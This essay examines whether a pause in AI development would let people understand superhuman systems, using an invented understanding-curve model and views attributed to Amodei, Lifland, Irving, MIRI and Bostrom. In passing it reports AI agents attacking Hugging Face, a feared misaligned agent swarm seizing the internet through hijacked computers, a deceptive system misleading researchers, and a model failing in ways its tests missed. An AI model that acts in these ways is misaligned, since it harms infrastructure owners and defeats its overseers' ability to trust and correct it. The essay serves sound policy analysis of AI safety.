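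Nobody has measured how much more it would take to build a system far above human level if people had to be able to read it. The experiments with the most readable mechanisms used models that complete simple Python programs or write children's stories. Even a precise ratio for these models would be weak evidence about a system that outperforms every team of experts, because the ratio might stay the same, rise slowly or rise sharply at some point in between.

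Researchers would need to measure how much more computing a readable system needs than an equally capable unrestricted one, at many levels of capability and with the same standard of readability each time. They would also have to check that the system's explanations were true, which gets harder as its work moves beyond what its human checkers can do. Chess might be a reasonable place to start, since chess programs have been far stronger than people for two decades. Researchers could build a series of engines whose reasons strong players can follow, and measure how much extra computing each needs to match an unrestricted engine. If the extra computing rose steeply as the engines passed the best human players, that would be the first direct evidence that readability takes a prohibitive amount of computing above human level, at least in chess.

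## Whether a pause in development would buy understanding

A laboratory without rivals could study its current system for decades before building the next one. Real developers could come closest to this with a pause, an agreed or voluntary halt to building more capable systems during which people can still study the existing ones. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, more than a thousand employees of AI companies and many of the companies' critics called for some kind of slowdown. They disagreed about whether it should last weeks, years or decades, and most wanted the time for safety in general, of which understanding is only one part.

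### What people could do with the time

Researchers could spend a pause explaining the models that already exist. This is the most achievable aim, since progress on understanding fixed networks has continued, though slowly. However, these explanations would help with a later system only to the extent that it worked in the same way.

During a pause, researchers could also look for a theory that carries over to stronger models. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, an account of how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. Such a theory might let people forecast what a new model would do before studying it in detail.

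Engineers could develop readable designs during a pause, when nobody gains by building a cheaper system that people can't read. Those designs would still matter afterwards only if developers kept using them, so the designs would have to become cheaper or be required by law.

People could also become better able to understand AI during a pause. Universities could train more specialists, although a two-year pause would be too short for a new student to finish a doctorate. Some people would go further and try to make humans more intelligent, which might let them understand things that no amount of study could teach people today.

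### Two curves that start alike

A small invented model shows why a short pause might teach people less than they hope. Suppose people need 100 units of understanding for a particular superhuman system and have 20 when the pause begins. After *t* years they have

*U*(*t*) = *K* − (*K* − 20) · e^(−*rt*)

where *K* is the most they could ever reach and *r* sets how quickly they approach it. If *K* is 120, the system's opacity is contingent, because enough time would remove it. If *K* is 60, the opacity is intrinsic.

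| Years of pause | Understanding if *K* = 120 and *r* = 0.1 | Understanding if *K* = 60 and *r* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 29 |
| 2 | 38 | 36 |
| 5 | 59 | 49 |
| 10 | 83 | 57 |
| 16 | 100 | 59 |

In both cases, understanding initially grows at 10 units a year. After two years the cases differ by only about two units, and no existing measure of understanding is nearly that precise. So a two-year pause would leave most of the gap open and would not show whether people could ever close it. After five years the difference is about 11 units, which a reasonably good measure might detect. During a long pause, people could therefore learn that understanding was within reach years before they achieved it.

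The pause helps by keeping the requirement fixed at 100. Suppose, without a pause, new models raised the requirement by 5 units a year. It would reach 120 after four years. By then, people's understanding would have reached only 53, even in the more favourable case. From then on they could never catch up, although 16 years of study would have been enough to understand the system they started with.

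Real progress would be less smooth than this. *K* is the ceiling for a given set of methods and readers, so a new method might make a flattened curve climb again.

### From an extra year to an unlimited halt

In 2025, Amodei called progress in AI "inexorable". By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wanted companies to slow down, because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

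Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying them would have taught little about alignment. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if slowing down gave people "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability levels, they could greatly reduce the risk of disaster by using that time to advance alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he expects interpretability to benefit, along with alignment, testing and the companies' day-to-day operations.

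His claim is about risk, and it could be true even if people understood little more after the two years. Better training might make models behave well for reasons that nobody could explain. In the invented model, two years add only 16 to 18 units of understanding, whichever case is true. He also doesn't propose a strict pause, since companies could keep training models as long as they took enough time to make them safe and outside evaluators confirmed it.

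The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Willison counts 1,324 signatories from AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, and Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world does not yet have such tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. It says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Society could make progress on all three without anybody understanding how a model works.

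Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says the signatories' difficulty is that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. This is good evidence that competitive pressure prevents laboratories from slowing down, but it doesn't show that they would understand their models if they did.

Pachocki believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable standards, not imposing a fixed delay.

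A rule that required developers to understand a system before building a stronger one would make the slowdown permanent if the system's opacity were intrinsic. If the rule only required the system to pass tests, the slowdown might end quickly and leave the system as opaque as before.

Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI safety debate and was later chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, wants a pause now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim the figure is precise. He expects the most basic disputes about AI to remain unsettled until it is too late to change course. The two curves illustrate this problem fairly well, because people waiting to learn which curve they were on would have to make most of the important decisions before they found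 out.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks one or two years would be far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down together. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as the United States needed to keep its lead.

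### Making the readers more capable

The longest proposed halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like their current understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI have proposed a treaty of unlimited duration to ban advanced AI and research into better algorithms. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) notes that the two still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest creating a team of genetically engineered people of extraordinary intelligence to help the world do it safely.

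This is the only proposal here meant to raise the ceiling, *K*, by changing the researchers. Suppose *K* is 60 and ten years of study have brought understanding to 57. If more capable researchers then raised *K* to 120 and the rate *r* stayed the same, understanding would reach 100 in less than five more years. Ordinary researchers could never have reached 100, because their ceiling was 60.

But enhancement might raise the ceiling only from 60 to 80, which would not be enough. It would also be slow, because people genetically modified before birth would need two or three decades to grow up and become researchers. The plan therefore makes sense only with a very long halt. As with brain implants, everyone else would have to trust these researchers' account of the system, unless the researchers could break it into parts that ordinary specialists could check.

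### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), argues that delay would itself do great harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 more years to live on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching beats never launching when

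(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. Launching now might still be worse than launching later, because safety research could reduce the risk in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and let *m*₁ be the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. If the initial risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, Bostrom's model says to launch when it has dropped to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*), where *s* = −ln(1 − *g*)

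With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives the following waiting times.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best time to launch |
|---|---|
| 1% | At once |
| 10% | After 9.4 years |
| 50% | After 3.9 years |
| 90% | After 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's model, the longest waits come when the risk falls at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if the risk hardly falls and soon unnecessary if it falls very quickly. If the risk falls only when people understand AI better, intrinsic opacity would shorten the pause he recommends, because waiting would add little understanding and so barely reduce the risk. The exception is when the initial risk is so high that, under his model, it is best never to launch.

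He also argues that a pause will do the most good after developers have built a system capable of being superintelligent but before they use it widely. Researchers could then study the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use it to help with the research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress, and very slow progress after that. In many versions of his model, the best course is therefore to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years.

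This is a reasonable account of how testing might improve, but it is less convincing as an account of how understanding would. Having the real system would help researchers greatly if it were somewhat above human level. If it were far above human level, they might study a perfect copy and still fail to follow what they found. A deceptive system could also mislead the people relying on its help, and developers would have to build something dangerous before the most useful research could start.

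Bostrom's most helpful suggestion here may be to choose a policy for responding to evidence instead of a fixed date. In another version of his model, researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by a fifth, and the results determine whether they launch or keep working. A pause to gain understanding could work the same way. It would continue while measured understanding kept rising, and if understanding levelled off, people would try new methods or reconsider the project.

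### Whether stronger models are necessary for progress

A halt in development might slow down understanding as well as capability. Pachocki says that OpenAI's progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely tied to general progress in AI. For instance, monitoring chains of thought became possible only when companies built models that reasoned in text. He also thinks researchers are unlikely to find a theory of generalisation soon without help from more powerful AI.

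The history supports him up to a point. Nick Cammarata could explain far more of GPT-2 XL in 2026 than in 2023, partly because he had better AI tools. But those tools would still be available during a pause. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. During a pause, the company could move much of that effort from building models to explaining them. The agents would still need supervision, since people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

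So the objection is weaker against a pause in 2026 than it would have been in 2023. If researchers made steady progress with today's agents during the first years of a pause, they would not need to build stronger ones. If they stopped making progress, Pachocki's argument would become more persuasive, although people would also have to understand the stronger agents.

A more serious worry is that what people learn from today's models may not apply to superhuman ones. Reed (2026) reports that Irving expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Amodei's comparison with bacteria can also count against his proposal. If studying the models of 2023 could tell people little about those of 2026, studying today's models might tell them little about much more capable ones.

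Developers could reduce this problem by taking smaller steps and pausing after each one. Researchers who understood one model would then have less to learn about the next. However, small steps help only if the system's workings change gradually, and they wouldn't help much if models began to rely on concepts that people can't form at some level of capability. Repeated pauses would at least give people a chance to notice that their explanations had started to fail before developers went much further.

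### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Developers might move to countries that had not agreed to it, or continue in secret. If governments exempted national security, armed forces could take over work that civilian companies had stopped. In each case, somebody would still be building more capable systems, with less outside scrutiny and probably less published research on how they worked.

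A pause might also be followed by a sudden jump in the computing power used to train models. Suppose a five-year agreement stopped companies from training larger models, but each year better chips and algorithms doubled the effective computing power that a given budget could buy. When the agreement ended, companies could immediately train models with 32 times as much effective computing power for the same budget. People might have come to understand the old models quite well by then, but much of that knowledge might be irrelevant to the new ones.

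Negotiators could try to prevent this by limiting how quickly developers scale up afterwards. Lifland favours restricting the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would also slow the discovery of better algorithms. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who would make secret work harder in the companies that accept them. Neither measure would be enough without a way to deal with developers who refuse to take part, and Bostrom warns that strict global enforcement could lead towards totalitarian government.

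Bostrom also expects that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people will be less willing to agree to another when it would be useful. In both of the invented cases, a two-year pause might well look like a failure, since understanding would still be below 40 when people need 100. Advocates who promised a solution within two years could make it harder to get the 16 years that success might require.

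A single world laboratory would have the opposite problem. Bostrom observes that people who repeatedly put off a launch by a little might never launch, and that competition would probably prevent this. He regards indefinite delay as a danger, but it could be the right result for someone who thinks developers should wait until they understand their systems.

### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, but neither used a pause for the kind of long study that the strongest advocates of pausing want.

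In July, OpenAI reported that it had stopped employees from using a new model for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), researchers used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment on long tasks. They added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control, then restored limited access. This was useful safety work that required finding out how the model had misbehaved, but people can do all of it without explaining how the network works internally.

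OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after the attack on Hugging Face. Toner called this a positive sign. The pause shows that a leading company can stop part of its work when it is worried enough, even with rivals close behind.

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model may have helped people understand its models a little, since one of the delay's main aims was alignment research, which can include interpretability. But the delay may have gained less time than it seems, because the company's other research continued. In Lifland's forecasting model, putting off this stage of training by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. In the invented model, where understanding initially grows by 10 units a year, three days would add less than a tenth of a unit. This calculation leaves out any change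 in staff, so people the company moved to safety work could still achieve much more.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. He says Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely.

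One of his proposals is to wait between building a new model and using it to improve its successors, which would give researchers some time to study each model before it influenced the next. He suggests starting with 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying 14. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14 days would delay it by about two weeks. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait, and he stresses that his estimates are very uncertain.

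Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is especially relevant to understanding, because a company could carry out every assessment, let in evaluators and wait the full 90 days, and still be unable to explain why its model does what it does. Whether that is acceptable depends on how safe people can make a model without understanding it.

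### What a pause is worth if understanding never comes

If understanding can't rise above 60 when people need 100, a pause could still raise it from 20 to nearly 60, which might be enough to recognise some dangerous plans or find some faults in training. People could also use the time to secure their computer systems and improve oversight. After about ten years, understanding would have levelled off, and if several different methods had stalled at about the same level, people would have much better evidence of a limit than they have now.

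About 170,000 people die each day, so about 62 million would die during each year that development was paused to seek this understanding. Many of them would have died without the pause, since even a successful superintelligence would need time to develop and distribute cures. But enough lives are at stake that an endless pause needs a better justification than the hope that researchers will eventually understand superhuman AI.

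The alternative is not to build what people can't understand. According to the Center for AI Safety, over 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute open letter supporting a moratorium on superintelligence. Under the letter's terms, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Both conditions concern safety, so they would rule out a permanently opaque system only if people couldn't establish its safety another way, such as by verification.

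Bostrom's calculations don't settle the matter, because the answer changes with the assumptions. Suppose the risk is 50% and waiting can't reduce it. In the simplest version of his model, the highest acceptable risk is 97%, so people should launch. If they value each future year 3% less than the year before, which is the medium rate in his paper, the limit falls to about 44%, and they should never launch. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the limit rises to about 72%, and they should launch. All these versions consider only people alive today. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that other important factors would have to be weighed before anyone could say which timeline was best overall. Someone who also cared about future generations would put more weight on avoiding extinction, because extinction would prevent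 all of them from living.

People could still build AI systems up to the level they understood, and raise the limit as their tools or abilities improved. If the limit were 60, they could use any system that required 60 units or less, which might include many of the medical and scientific tools they wanted. But they would go without the solutions that only a more opaque system could find.

Keeping to that limit would be hard if even one developer could gain by crossing it. Competition might therefore still matter a great deal even if the most capable systems were inherently opaque. Ending competition would not help people understand those systems, but it might allow them not to build them.
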